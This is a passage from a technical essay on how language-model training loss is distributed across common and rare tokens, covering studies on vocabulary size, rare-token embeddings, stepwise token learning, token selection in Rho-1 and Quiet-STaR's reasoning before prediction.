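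Hu and Wang also cite evidence that models do not simply copy the length of solutions they have seen. When developers trained smaller models to imitate a reasoning model's output, the average correlation with human response times fell from 0.64 to 0.34. If imitation were enough, the smaller models should have kept most of that correlation. The correlation seems to depend more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model to get answers right.

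Researchers have since extended the comparison to abductive reasoning, which is inferring the best explanation from the evidence. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) says the observed match may come from similar constraints on people and models, but does not claim that they use the same mechanism.

This evidence can help to rank problems by difficulty, but it doesn't show how often sentences on ordinary web pages call for reasoning, because researchers chose the problems for that feature. The number of tokens a model writes before an answer also differs from the surprisal of the answer itself, which next-token training reduces.

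### Effort before and after a word

The training loss on a token depends only on the probability the model gave it beforehand. Much of a reader's effort comes after seeing the word, so reading times can lead us to overestimate or underestimate the loss.

Readers take a long time on the "was" in the sentence about the lamb, but most of the loss on that word is irreducible. Very few sentences that begin "The girl fed the lamb" continue with "was", so even an ideal model would give it a low probability.

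In the sentence about the bus passengers, by contrast, arithmetic could remove all of the model's surprisal at "four", but a reader can accept the word and move on without checking the sum. A reader who does the subtraction might do it earlier, at "three got off", or pause at the end of the sentence. Reading studies usually leave out the last word of each sentence, so they could miss that pause.

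Reading data can therefore reveal one part of what next-token training rewards: knowledge that makes a model's expectations differ from a reader's. The data are most informative about names and other rare words. They can't separate reducible from irreducible loss, or show whether a model would need an inference to predict a word. To find out how much training rewards such inferences, researchers have to directly measure the loss on different kinds of words.

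## How the loss divides between common and rare words

A word can have low surprisal each time it appears and still account for much of the training loss, because the loss adds up every occurrence. In an invented example, common words make up 80% of a text and have a loss of 2 bits each, while rare words make up the other 20% and have a loss of 8 bits each. Their contributions to the average are

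common words: 0.8 × 2 bits = 1.6 bits

rare words: 0.2 × 8 bits = 1.6 bits

Suppose 80% of the words in a text are common and 20% are rare, and the loss on a rare word is four times the loss on a common one. Each group then contributes half the total loss. If a change to the model lowers the loss by 0.1 bits on every common word and raises it by 0.3 bits on every rare one, the average loss falls by 0.08 − 0.06 = 0.02 bits. Training therefore favours the change, even though it makes the model worse at predicting rare words.

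### What a larger vocabulary changes

Developers make a trade of this kind when they give a model a larger vocabulary. In *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, Chung and Kim (2025) trained models with vocabularies of 24,000 to 196,000 tokens on the same data with the same training settings. The main model had 85 million parameters, not counting those that represent individual tokens. They trained it on about 40 billion characters (7.5 billion tokens) of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and tested it on another 5 billion. When a tokeniser split a word, they added up the losses on its pieces.

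The table gives the losses in nats for the smallest and largest vocabularies, including two larger experiments.

| Parameters and size of text sample | 2,500 most frequent words | 20,000 rarest words | All text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 million, 10 billion tokens | 4.07 → 3.98 | 11.18 → 13.40 | 3.18 → 3.14 |
| 85 million, 30 billion tokens | 3.85 → 3.74 | 10.20 → 11.79 | 2.99 → 2.94 |
| 450 million, 10 billion tokens | 3.77 → 3.68 | 9.69 → 12.76 | 2.99 → 2.89 |

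Even the smallest vocabulary has a single token for nearly all of the 2,500 frequent words, so a larger vocabulary mostly adds tokens for rarer words. A small vocabulary splits a rare word into pieces that also occur in other words, which gives the model many examples of each piece. Once the word has its own token, the model has to learn that token from the word's few occurrences. Chung and Kim attribute the higher loss on rare words to this lack of data.

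In the first experiment, the rare words lost over 20 times as much as the frequent words gained. If every occurrence of a frequent word gained 0.1 nats, the rare words would have to make up about 3% of the text to cancel the gain. The average loss fell, so the rare words presumably make up less than that.

The 2,500 frequent words make up 74.4% of FineWeb-Edu and 75.5% of OpenWebText, and Chung and Kim report that they account for nearly 75% of the total loss. But the averages in the table can't be averages over occurrences. If three quarters of the text had a loss of 4.07 nats per word, the rest would need a loss of only about 0.6 nats per word for the overall average to be 3.18. Chung and Kim seem to have weighted each of the 2,500 words equally, however often it occurs, so the column reflects ordinary nouns, verbs and adjectives more than "the" and "of".

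The 75% share of the loss is also hard to reconcile with other results. It implies that frequent words have about the same average loss per occurrence as other words, but rare words have had a much higher loss wherever researchers have measured it. The share also varies between models. It was about 48% for the Pythia model with 160 million parameters and almost 70% for those with 1 billion and 6.9 billion. It seems safer to say that frequent words account for somewhere between half and three quarters of the loss.

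A larger vocabulary also adds parameters, because each token needs its own. When Chung and Kim shrank the rest of the model to compensate, a vocabulary of 49,000 tokens gave a loss of 3.56 nats, much higher than the 3.18 nats of a model of about the same total size with 24,000 tokens. A larger vocabulary therefore helps only if the rest of the model stays large enough.

### Whether easier common words mean better benchmark scores

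Chung and Kim also argue that the improvement on frequent words explains why models with larger vocabularies do better on benchmarks. The same 2,500 words make up 76% to 78% of the text in three sets of test questions (ARC-Easy, HellaSwag and SciQ) and about 72% in a fourth, PIQA. The average score on the four rose from 54.7% to 55.4% when Chung and Kim increased the vocabulary from 24,000 to 49,000 tokens. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) compared training collections and found that models scored higher when the word frequencies in their training text were closer to those in the benchmark.

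But almost any English text would have a similar overlap in common words. A science question uses "the" and "of" many times, while its answer may depend on one noun.

*SuperBPE* (Liu, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that average loss is the link. The team trained two models with 8 billion parameters, each on about 330 billion tokens and with a vocabulary of 200,000. One used an ordinary tokeniser, and the other used one that can combine several words, such as "by the way", into a single token.

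| | Ordinary tokens | Multi-word tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in bits per byte | 0.7465 | 0.7482 |
| Average score on 30 benchmarks | 39.8% | 43.8% |

The model with multi-word tokens had a slightly higher loss than the model with the ordinary tokeniser but did better on 25 of the 30 benchmarks. It also had fewer tokens with very low or very high loss. When the tokens "the", "of" and "to" were left out, its loss was lower than the ordinary model's by 0.02 bits per byte. These words are usually easy to predict, and they appear as separate tokens about ten times as often with the ordinary tokeniser, so they bring down that model's average loss.

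Liu and colleagues suggest that benchmarks mostly score the hardest tokens, which the multi-word model predicts better. The clearest exception is LAMBADA, which tests the prediction of final words that depend on the broader context. The multi-word model led on this test for most of training but ended at 70.6%, compared with 77.0% for the ordinary model, so having fewer very high losses doesn't guarantee better use of context.

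### Why rare tokens' embeddings get few updates

A model has an embedding for each token, a list of numbers that it looks up whenever the token appears in its input. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, derive a limit on how much gradient a token's embedding can receive during training:

expected sum of squared gradients ≤ τ × f × B × T × G²

Here τ is the number of training steps, f is the token's share of the text, B is the number of passages in a batch, T is the number of tokens in each passage, and G² is the largest squared gradient the token's embedding can receive in one step. If the token isn't in the batch, its embedding receives no gradient. If each position in the batch is an independent draw, the chance that the token appears is 1 − (1 − f)^(B×T), which is at most f × B × T. Multiplying f × B × T by G² and τ gives the limit.

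In one example, a model trains on 200 billion tokens in batches of 8 passages, each 2,048 tokens long, which takes about 12.2 million steps. A token that appears once in 120 million tokens occurs about 1,660 times in the run, nearly always in different batches, so its embedding gets about 1,660 updates. A token that makes up 0.83% of the text is in practically every batch, so its embedding gets about 12.2 million updates, over 7,000 times as many.

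Jaiswal and colleagues put the gap between common and rare tokens at five or six orders of magnitude. They get six by counting occurrences, but a token gets only one update per batch, however many times it occurs there. Their formula doesn't support five orders of magnitude either. With their numbers and their assumption that squared gradients differ by at most a factor of ten, it implies only that the rare token receives at most about 0.14% of the common token's total. The gap in the number of updates also depends on the batch size. With batches of 4 million tokens, the run would have only 50,000 steps, and the rare token would appear in about 1,600 of them.

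This limit applies only to a token's input embedding, which the model uses after the token has appeared. A poorly trained embedding for "Carrington" makes it harder to predict what follows the name. When the model fails to predict "Carrington" itself, the gradient goes to the output layer and then to the weights that all tokens share. The gradient on the name's logit depends on how surprising the name was in context, not on how rare it is.

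The shared weights can therefore learn from rare words as a group. Suppose a text contains 1,000 different surnames, each appearing ten times. Each surname's embedding gets at most ten updates, but the shared weights get 10,000 examples from which to learn that surnames tend to follow first names, or that a name used earlier in the text is likely to appear again.

Some models use one embedding table for both input and output. A rare token's embedding then also receives a gradient whenever the model predicts another token, although most of these gradients are tiny. Jaiswal and colleagues don't think this solves the problem. Chung and Kim found that sharing the table hardly changed the loss (with the largest vocabulary, it was 3.134 nats with sharing and 3.136 without).

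To address this, Jaiswal and colleagues propose giving each token several additional embeddings and feeding them into every layer of the model. They sorted about 65,500 different tokens into tenths by frequency and compared a 1-billion-parameter model with a version that had eight extra embedding tables. The loss fell by 0.70 nats (9%) on the rarest tenth and by 0.07 nats (2.4%) on the most frequent tenth. These percentages imply that the original model had a loss of about 7.8 nats on the rarest tokens and 2.8 on the most frequent. The result fits the idea that a lack of updates was holding back the rare tokens, but the extra tables also gave the model more parameters for storing facts about each token.

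### Content words and the beginnings of words

Models also predict some parts of speech much better than others. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) compares content words, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, with function words, such as "the" and "of". It reports how often the true next token was outside GPT-2's ten most likely tokens, across 600 passages and three model sizes.

| Tokens in | Outside the top ten | Range across parts of speech |
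|---|---|---|
| Content words | 42.4% | 35.2%–54.5% |
| Function words | 12.0% | 6.7%–26.0% |

These figures describe rank, but they also imply a minimum average loss. A token in eleventh place or lower has a probability of at most 1/11, so its surprisal is at least 3.46 bits. Tokens in content words therefore have an average loss of at least 0.424 × 3.46 = 1.5 bits, and the minimum for function words is 0.4 bits. The actual averages are higher, since the other tokens also have some loss.

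More context can reduce at least part of the loss on content words. *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* (Kajikawa, Ai and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-2's surprisal given only the last two tokens with its surprisal given up to 1,023. The longer context lowered surprisal for every part of speech, but most of all for names, other nouns, verbs, numerals and adjectives. Like the reading studies that shortened the context, this comparison doesn't show how much of the drop comes from inference and how much from copying earlier words.

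Disagreement between models is another sign of reducible loss, because two models that give different probabilities in the same context can't both match the true ones. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) compares models that differ only in the random choices made at the start of training. Across runs of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, predictions generally became more alike for verbs but not for nouns.

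Function words also seem to need less processing. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), they became a model's top candidate in earlier layers than nouns, verbs and adjectives did. By the tenth layer, the top candidate matched the model's final choice almost twice as often when that choice was a function word or punctuation mark.

Most of the loss within a word tends to fall at the beginning. *Ask a Local* (2025) gives the example of a tokeniser that splits "Word" into "Wo" and "rd", where "rd" is easier to predict once "Wo" is known. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, show a similar pattern in more detail with models that predict one byte at a time, usually one letter in English. They compared these with models that predict ordinary tokens, dividing each token's loss equally among its bytes.

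| Model | Bytes with a loss under 0.1 bits | Over 4 bits | Over 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte model, 1 billion parameters | 56.6% | 7.4% | 0.82% |
| Token model, 1 billion parameters | 16.3% | 2.4% | 0.22% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 27.2% | 1.2% | 0.09% |

In the byte model, the 7.4% of bytes with the highest loss contribute at least 0.30 bits to the average loss per byte, and the 56.6% with the lowest loss contribute at most 0.06 bits. The high losses occur mainly near the boundaries of short chunks of text that roughly correspond to tokens. When Wang and colleagues averaged the byte model's losses over whole tokens, most of the difference between the byte and token models disappeared.

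A long rare word usually has one high-loss token near its beginning, followed by lower-loss tokens that complete the spelling. The high-loss token may itself be common, like the "mat" in "matron". Later tokens aren't always easy to predict, though. *How Well Does First-Token Entropy Approximate Word Entropy as a Psycholinguistic Predictor?* (2025) found that uncertainty about the first token understates uncertainty about the whole word, and by a larger proportion for nouns and adjectives than for prepositions.

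### Is the reward concentrated in rare tokens?

Rare words account for a larger share of the total loss than of the text, but not most of it. By Chung and Kim's figures, words outside the 2,500 most common make up about a quarter of the text and account for between a quarter and half of the loss. Content words among the top 2,500 probably account for much of the rest.

In terms of improvement, the answer depends on how rare the words are. Chung and Kim compared smaller and larger models on the first 2,500 and last 10,000 entries in a list of 333,333 words from the web. The losses are in nats:

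| Models | Frequent words | Rare words |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion → 7 billion parameters | 3.01 → 2.55 | 4.99 → 4.93 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion → 7 billion parameters | 2.60 → 2.20 | 4.27 → 4.19 |

Chung and Kim's result may be compatible with the reading studies, where Oh and colleagues found that larger models improved most on the rarest fifth of words, because the two define rare words differently. Oh and colleagues' rarest fifth made up a fifth of the text, while each of Chung and Kim's rare words appears only about once in 100 million words. Chung and Kim's frequent words include many ordinary nouns and adjectives. Both results would make sense if larger models gain most on content words that are common enough to provide many examples but hard to predict from the few words before them.

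Training can increase the loss on the rarest words. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 196,000 tokens has a loss of about 12.2 nats on each token. Chung and Kim's trained model had an average loss of 13.4 nats on the 20,000 rarest words, so it did worse than an untrained model on many of those that were single tokens, because it had learned that these words almost never occur.

The strongest evidence that training rewards rare tokens is their reducible loss per occurrence, but these tokens occur too seldom to affect the average loss much. Jaiswal and colleagues lowered the loss on the rarest tenth of tokens by 0.70 nats, so at least that much was reducible. This was ten times the reduction they achieved on the most frequent tenth. However, the rarest three tenths make up at most 0.15% of the text they used to count frequencies, so even a gain of 0.70 nats on all of those tokens would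 lower the average loss by only about 0.001 nats. The most frequent tenth makes up more than half of the text, so a gain of 0.07 nats there lowers the average by at least 0.03 nats, over 30 times as much.

These are minimum figures. They can't show how much of the reducible loss requires inference, because the average for a frequent word such as "No" is taken over every use of the word.

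## When individual tokens are learned, and training that favours some of them

To find out when a model starts to get the prime-number question right, researchers have to follow the loss on that one "No", in that one passage, as training goes on. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, followed individual tokens in this way to explain why the average loss falls so regularly. As developers add training steps, text or parameters, the average loss usually follows a power law:

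average loss = E + k × x^(−α)

Here x is the number of steps, the amount of text or the size of the model, E is a floor, and k and α are constants. The regularity might come from the optimiser, or the loss on each token might follow its own power law. Or the model might learn different tokens at different times, in which case the smooth curve only describes how many tokens it learns at each stage. Wang and colleagues found evidence for the last explanation.

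### Sudden drops that add up to a smooth curve

They carried out more than 110 training runs on a mix of Chinese and English text, including web pages, books, papers, mathematics, reasoning problems and code.

| What they varied | Runs | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 1, plus 2 repeats | 1.5 billion | 300 billion |
| Amount of text | 50 | 290 million | 1–35 billion |
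| Model size | 60 | about 400 million to 6 billion | 10 billion each |

The largest models therefore saw fairly little text, and the longest run used a medium-sized model.

The loss on a single token typically stayed on a plateau, fell over a short stretch of training and then settled on a lower plateau. In the repeated runs, which started from different random seeds, the same token dropped at about the same point. This makes it unlikely that the timing is an accident of the optimiser. To each token's loss, Wang and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve, the sigmoid:

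loss at step t ≈ final loss + Δ × [1 − σ(λ(t − τ))], where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The learning time τ is the middle of the drop in loss, Δ is the drop's total size, and λ is its sharpness. For example, take a token whose loss falls from 5 nats to 1, with τ at step 20,000 and λ = 0.001. Its loss is 4.5 nats at step 18,000, 3 at step 20,000 and 1.5 at step 22,000. The loss falls fastest at τ, at a rate of Δλ/4 per step, and hardly changes long before or after. So at any moment, nearly all of the improvement in the average loss comes from tokens in the middle of their drop.

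A power law appears if fewer and fewer tokens drop as training goes on. In this invented example, each token loses 2 nats in a single jump:

| Training step | Tokens still to drop | Loss still to remove, averaged over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16% | 0.32 nats |
| 4,000 | 8% | 0.16 nats |
| 16,000 | 4% | 0.08 nats |
| 64,000 | 2% | 0.04 nats |

The remaining loss halves each time the length of training quadruples, which is a power law with α = 0.5, although no individual token's loss follows that curve.

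To test whether real training works like this, Wang and colleagues replaced each token's drop with one average shape, placed at that token's learning time, and added up the results. The sum closely matched the actual rate at which the average loss fell, whether they varied steps, text or model size. The match also held for a small model with 19 million parameters, on three mixtures of training text and with two tokenisers, where the sum explained 95.5% to 98.8% of the variance in that rate.

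The match is partly expected, because the learning times and the average shape both come from the losses that the sum has to reproduce. The method has to work if the size and sharpness of a drop don't depend on when it happens, and the main finding is that they hardly do. They also vary little between kinds of text. The median drop was 0.815 (presumably in nats) on general web pages, 0.806 on reasoning problems and 0.855 on code. By this measure, learning a typical token lowers the loss about as much in a reasoning problem as on a web page.

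### Skills learned in order of use

What a model learns when a token's loss drops is a separate question, which the sigmoid can't answer. One theory comes from Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They propose that prediction depends on a large number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A model either has a quantum or doesn't. Some quanta are useful more often than others, and a well-trained model acquires them in that order. Their last assumption is that the frequencies of use follow a power law, so that the share of tokens that depend on quantum number k is

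p(k) = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

where dividing by ζ(α+1) makes the shares add up to one. In the simplest version, every token depends on exactly one quantum, and its average loss is b before the model acquires that quantum and a afterwards. A model with the first n quanta then has an average loss of

L(n) = a + (b − a) × [p(n+1) + p(n+2) + …]

Replacing the sum with an integral gives

L(n) ≈ a + (b − a) / (α ζ(α+1)) × n^(−α)

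which is a power law in the number of quanta. If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the size of the model, and the loss follows a power law in size with the same exponent α. More text helps less. With α = 1, for instance, the second quantum is a quarter as common as the first, and the twentieth a quarter as common as the tenth. A model that needs a fixed number of examples of each must therefore read four times as much text to acquire twice as many quanta. That halves the remaining loss, as in the invented table above. In general the exponent for text is α/(α+1).

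Measured exponents are much smaller. Michaud and colleagues found an exponent of 0.083 for model size across the first six Pythia models, so doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by about 5.6%.

The theory helps to separate rare words from rare skills. The "No" of the prime-number question is a common word, but the model can't learn to predict it there until it can test a number for divisibility, a skill that helps with few tokens in ordinary text. Predicting a rare surname may only require repeating a name from earlier in the passage, which is useful very often. If the theory is right, the model learns an inference earlier the more often that kind of inference is useful, regardless of how profound the inference is or how unusual the word is. But the simple version also assumes that all quanta reduce loss by the same amount each time they apply and are equally hard to acquire,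 and a multi-step inference is probably harder to acquire than an equally common stock phrase.

Michaud and colleagues constructed a task to show that the mechanism can work. For each of 500 puzzles, their networks had to determine whether three particular digits in a string of zeros and ones had an even or odd sum. The puzzles' frequencies followed a power law. The loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then dropped suddenly, the networks learned common puzzles before rare ones, and the average loss followed a smooth power law.

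The results for language were messier. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models on about 10 million tokens of test text. Losses near zero were by far the most common, but most of the average loss came from tokens with losses of around 5 to 10 bits. On some tokens, the loss dropped at one particular model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. Borrowing from genetics, they call a token monogenic if it depends on one quantum and polygenic if it depends on many, and they conclude that most tokens are probably polygenic. To predict "Carrington", for example, a model needs to recognise that a name is due, that it belongs to an astronomer, and which astronomer fits.

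This is hard to reconcile with a single drop per token. It may be partly because a sigmoid can describe only one drop, so fitting one captures the largest and leaves the rest as noise. Wang and colleagues present the sigmoid as a simple way to find the main drop, not as an exact law, and the individual curves they show are ones with an especially clear signal. A sigmoid with a low λ can also fit a gradual improvement. Their results support the general idea that a smooth loss curve conceals many separate events, but they don't show that each event is the model learning one indivisible skill. Michaud and colleagues tried to find such skills in a language model by grouping tokens that affected its parameters in similar ways. The frequencies of the groups roughly followed the power law that the theory predicts, though they call this result tentative.

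### Which tokens come late

Wang and colleagues sorted the tokens of their test set in three ways and compared average learning times:

| Sorted by | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of text | Books, papers and general web pages, followed by mathematics and factual knowledge | Reasoning problems, questions and answers, and last of all code |
| Overall frequency of the token | Common | Rare |
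| Context needed | A few tokens | More than 256 tokens |

They measured the context needed to predict a token as the shortest context with which the model predicted it 90% as well as with the full context.

All three patterns fit with inference being learned late, but they would also appear if inference played no part. Rare tokens include names, and a token that needs a long context may only repeat a name from the previous page. Code has its own vocabulary and layout, and when any kind of text is learned must depend partly on how much of it is in the training data. Even in a reasoning problem, most tokens are probably grammar and stock phrasing. Because each comparison looks at only one property, we can't tell whether reasoning problems would still be learned late if their words were as common, and their contexts as short, as those of web pages.

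Wang and colleagues propose that a token's loss drops when the model has learned the last of the patterns needed to predict it. Complex patterns are built from simpler ones, so there are more complex patterns than simple ones, but each is rarer. If each level of complexity had four times as many patterns as the one below, and each pattern was an eighth as common, the number of patterns at frequency f would be proportional to f^(−2/3), another power law. They also assume that learning time grows exponentially with each level. This is a plausible explanation for the long tail of tokens learned late, but it is a sketch, and it treats an obscure idiom the same way as a chain of deductions.

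Chang, Tu and Bergen, in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, tried to separate several of these influences statistically. They trained a 124-million-parameter model five times, each with a different random start and text order, and recorded the surprisal of a million unseen tokens at 222 points in each run. They used a regression to predict each token's learning curve from six properties, starting with its frequency.

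Frequent tokens reached a lower surprisal, and reached it sooner. After allowing for frequency, the other strong influence was how well the previous four tokens predicted the next one, which mainly affected how low the surprisal ended up and how stable it was. Tokens with more text before them had a lower final surprisal but took longer to learn. Nouns took longer than verbs, adjectives and adverbs, even after the regression allowed for the other properties. The effects of context length and part of speech were small. Simple statistics, namely the frequencies of tokens and of five-token sequences, therefore explain much of the order in which a small model learns, as they do in the n-gram phases that Michaelov and colleagues found.

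When a token counts as learned depends on the definition. Chang and colleagues count a token as learned once its surprisal first falls halfway from the random-guess level to the lowest level it ever reaches. With their vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a random guess has a surprisal of about 15.6 bits, so even a token that the model eventually predicts with near certainty counts as learned at 7.8 bits, when its probability is about 1 in 220. In the sentence about the bus passengers, the model had a surprisal of only 3 bits on "four" before it could do the subtraction. By this measure, it would already have learned the token just by predicting that a small number came next.

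The sigmoids of Wang and colleagues seem to capture later changes, because their median drop of 0.8 nats is far too small to include the whole fall from random guessing. But if predictions of a token improve once when the model learns to expect a number and again when it learns to subtract, a single learning time can record only one of these events.

### Tokens that models forget or never learn

Surprisal on a token can also rise again after it has fallen. Chang and colleagues measured this by adding up the increases along a smoothed version of each token's surprisal curve. Tokens that were unlikely given the previous four were the most prone to these increases. Nouns and punctuation marks were also among the more prone types.

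Most of this forgetting isn't random. A typical token's learning curve in one run was closer to its curve in another run than to 99.93% of the other curves. Because every run shuffled the text differently, a sudden change that recurs at about the same stage can't be due to the passages the model had just read. Chang and colleagues infer that some kinds of learning become possible only after a model has learned something else. This would fit an inference that depends on several simpler abilities, but the researchers didn't sort the tokens by whether predicting them required such an inference.

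Of 269 tokens that had large increases in surprisal during training but ended with very low surprisal, 92% showed a sudden rise of more than 2.5 bits that later reversed. Perhaps the model had replaced a crude rule with a better one that took time to work.

In other cases a rise in surprisal may be a sign of progress. If a joke reads "On the first day of Christmas my true love gave to me a toaster", a model that learns the song will correctly give "toaster" a lower probability than before, because "partridge" follows far more often. Chang and colleagues accept that a model's predictions may be improving overall while its surprisal on a particular token rises.

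The model barely improves on some tokens during training. Among 32 tokens with very high final surprisal and very little forgetting, 78% had surprisal that never moved more than 20% from where it started. Such tokens can also distort the learning times, because surprisal that never falls far can reach its lowest point early. Chang and colleagues looked at 122 tokens that were especially unlikely after the previous four but seemed to be among the earliest learned. On 96% of them, the model never did more than 5% better than a random guess.

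The tokens that a model learns late, or never learns, include misprints and arbitrary choices as well as tokens that require difficult inferences. To train on the useful tokens, developers need a way to tell them from the rest.

### Training on tokens with excess loss

Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Tokens Are What You Need for Pretraining*, proposed a way to do this and used it to train models that they call Rho-1. They began by training TinyLlama, an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters, on another 15 billion tokens from mathematical web pages. They saved a copy after every billion tokens and sorted about 320,000 test tokens by how the loss changed:

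| Loss during the extra training | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Low throughout | 51% |
| High, then low | 26% |
| Low, then high | 12% |
| High throughout | 11% |

Only about a quarter of the tokens improved markedly. Lin and colleagues suspect that the tokens in the last row are mostly unpredictable, and they found that many tokens whose loss kept fluctuating were noise. These shares come from one kind of text and a model that had already learned a lot, so they don't apply to training from scratch.

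Loss alone can't tell a developer which high-loss tokens are worth training on. Lin and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the reference model, on a smaller set of carefully chosen text, and scored each token by its excess loss:

excess loss = loss of the model in training − loss of the reference model

In each batch, they kept the tokens with the highest excess loss, 60% of them for the smaller of their two models and 70% for the larger, and averaged the loss over those tokens only. The models still read the whole text, so a skipped token could help to predict later ones. An invented example shows how the rule works:

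| Token | Model in training | Reference model | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "of" in a stock phrase | 0.2 bits | 0.2 bits | 0 |
| Result of a fair eight-sided die | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 |
| Random characters in a user name | 12 bits | 12 bits | 0 |
| Answer to a sum | 3 bits | 0.5 bits | 2.5 bits |
| Name of a theorem | 8 bits | 3 bits | 5 bits |

Excess loss is a practical estimate of reducible loss. Sören Mindermann and colleagues had used the same formula in 2022 to select whole training examples for much smaller tasks. The estimate is unreliable for a single token, because the reference model may have predicted it well by chance, or may favour "large" over "big" because "large" is more common in its training text. The last two rows of the example suggest that the rule selects an answer that requires arithmetic for the same reason it selects a name that requires memory.

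The models were tested without further training on nine sets of mathematical and scientific questions, among them GSM8K (school arithmetic in words) and MATH (competition problems):

| Model and training | GSM8K | MATH | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion parameters, all tokens | 6.4% | 2.4% | 21.6% |
| 1.1 billion parameters, selected tokens | 29.8% | 14.0% | 38.1% |
| 7 billion parameters, all tokens | 42.9% | 22.2% | 55.8% |
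| 7 billion parameters, selected tokens | 66.9% | 31.0% | 66.2% |

The skipped tokens had a much higher loss than the selected ones, averaging roughly 3.6 compared with 0.9 in the smaller model. The skipped 40% therefore accounted for more than 70% of the total loss, yet the model got much better at mathematics without training on them. Their loss may have been higher partly because the model had stopped training on them.

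Part of the gain came from what the mathematical reference model had learned, rather than from ignoring noise. That model was trained on half a billion tokens of high-quality mathematics, some of it generated by GPT models. Its scores passed on information about what good solutions look like, which the models trained on all tokens didn't receive. When Lin and colleagues instead trained the reference model on the same web pages as the main model, and scored tokens by the reference model's own loss and uncertainty, the average on six of the tests rose only from 21.5% to 24.8%, and the GSM8K score rose from 6.3% to 7.1%.

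The gap also shrank when both versions were trained further on 69,000 worked solutions and could run programs to help with calculations. On MATH, the smaller model then scored 40.6% if its earlier training had used selected tokens and 38.4% if it had used all tokens. So part of the original advantage may have been familiarity with how solutions are written, which the ordinary model could learn later.

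Most of the tokens that the method selected were closely related to mathematics. Such tokens include notation, terminology, theorem names and the results of calculations, and Lin and colleagues didn't measure how much each contributed. Selection also helped on more general text. After another 80 billion tokens of web pages, code and mathematics, the model trained on selected tokens scored 6.8 points higher on average across 15 benchmarks, with the largest gains in code and mathematics. This is reasonable evidence that weighting every token equally isn't the most efficient way to teach those subjects. Researchers also select tokens in reinforcement learning.

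### Choosing text by when its tokens drop

Wang and colleagues tried a method that needs no curated text. They trained a 290-million-parameter model, estimated when it learned each of a billion tokens, and ranked passages by the share of their tokens whose loss dropped between steps 2,000 and 3,800. They then resumed training from step 2,000 with more of the highest-ranked passages and fewer of the lowest-ranked. The loss on ordinary test text fell 11% faster.

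In a second version, they used each passage's past losses to predict how much the model could still learn from it, and adjusted the mixture throughout training. In a run of 5 billion tokens, the model reached the same loss in roughly 11% fewer steps, a speedup of about 1.12 times. Neither figure includes the computation needed to measure the passages beforehand, though developers could reuse the measurements in later runs.

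The gains may be modest partly because Wang and colleagues could choose only whole passages, so the model also had to train on the text around the tokens whose loss was about to fall. A faster fall in average loss also doesn't necessarily mean better reasoning, because the method favours any token whose loss is about to fall, whether the model is about to learn a surname, a spelling or a form of argument.

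They isolated inference more successfully with an artificial task. A small transformer had to work out expressions of additions, subtractions and multiplications, using the numbers from 0 to 22 and wrapping round to 0 after 22. Only the final answer counted towards the loss. The expressions came in ten equally common lengths, and the model learned the shorter ones first. The average loss fell in a nearly straight line instead of following a power law, as expected if the mix of difficulties determines the shape of the curve.

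Here the model learned some tokens later than others even though they were no rarer and involved no names or facts. The longer expressions were also harder to memorise. There are only about 1,600 ways to combine two such numbers in a single operation, few enough for the model to memorise, but it would hardly ever see the same long expression twice. But many inferences in real text are also rarely repeated, and this is when Branwen expected models to learn a general procedure.

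The same task shows how much the reward for an inference depends on what the model can already do. Wang and colleagues resumed training partway through, with wrong answers in place of the correct ones for some of the expressions that the model was still far from learning. This made almost no difference to its progress over the next 10,000 steps, so the correct answers had been little more useful to it than random numbers, although their loss was entirely reducible. Extra practice helped most on expressions that the model was just about to learn. They shifted 10 percentage points of the training data to these from expressions it had mastered long before. The model then reached a target loss 2.3 times as fast when training resumed a quarter of the way through, and 5.6 times as fast when it resumed three quarters of the way through.

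## Which tokens become easier when a model reasons before predicting

The loss on a token can drop because a model has learned an inference or a fact, and the learning curve may look the same either way. A more direct test is to let a model write out its reasoning before it predicts the next token, and see which tokens its surprisal falls on.

A written thought adds no evidence about what comes next, because the model produces it from the same context, so it can remove only reducible loss when averaged over the possible continuations. Suppose a model guesses a face at random before the roll of the fair eight-sided die, then gives that face a probability of 1/2 and each of the others 1/14. Its surprisal is 1 bit if the guess is right and 3.8 bits if it is wrong. The average is about 3.5 bits, which is worse than the 3 bits without guessing. In the sentence about the bus passengers, a thought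 that subtracts three from seven could remove nearly all of the 3 bits of surprisal there.

### A thought after every token

Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024), in *Quiet-STaR*, trained Mistral 7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, to generate a short thought after every token of a web page. The training repeats three steps:

1. The model writes a thought after each token of a passage. It writes all the thoughts in parallel, so that each pass through the network adds one token to every thought. A thought can draw on the text before it but not on the other thoughts.
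2. The model predicts the text that follows, once with the thought and once without. A small additional network computes a weight w, and the final score for each possible token is w × (score with the thought) + (1 − w) × (score without it).
3. Reinforcement learning makes the more helpful thoughts more likely. The reward for a thought is the log-probability of the next few tokens after that thought, minus the average for all the thoughts the model tried at the same place.

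For example, if the next few tokens have a total surprisal of 6 bits after one thought and 9 bits after another, the average is 7.5 bits and the rewards are +1.5 and −1.5. Zelikman and colleagues used only the positive rewards, which made training more stable. The mixing weight matters because a model's first thoughts mostly make its predictions worse. When the researchers removed the weight and always used the prediction made after the thought, the model quickly learned to ignore its thoughts.

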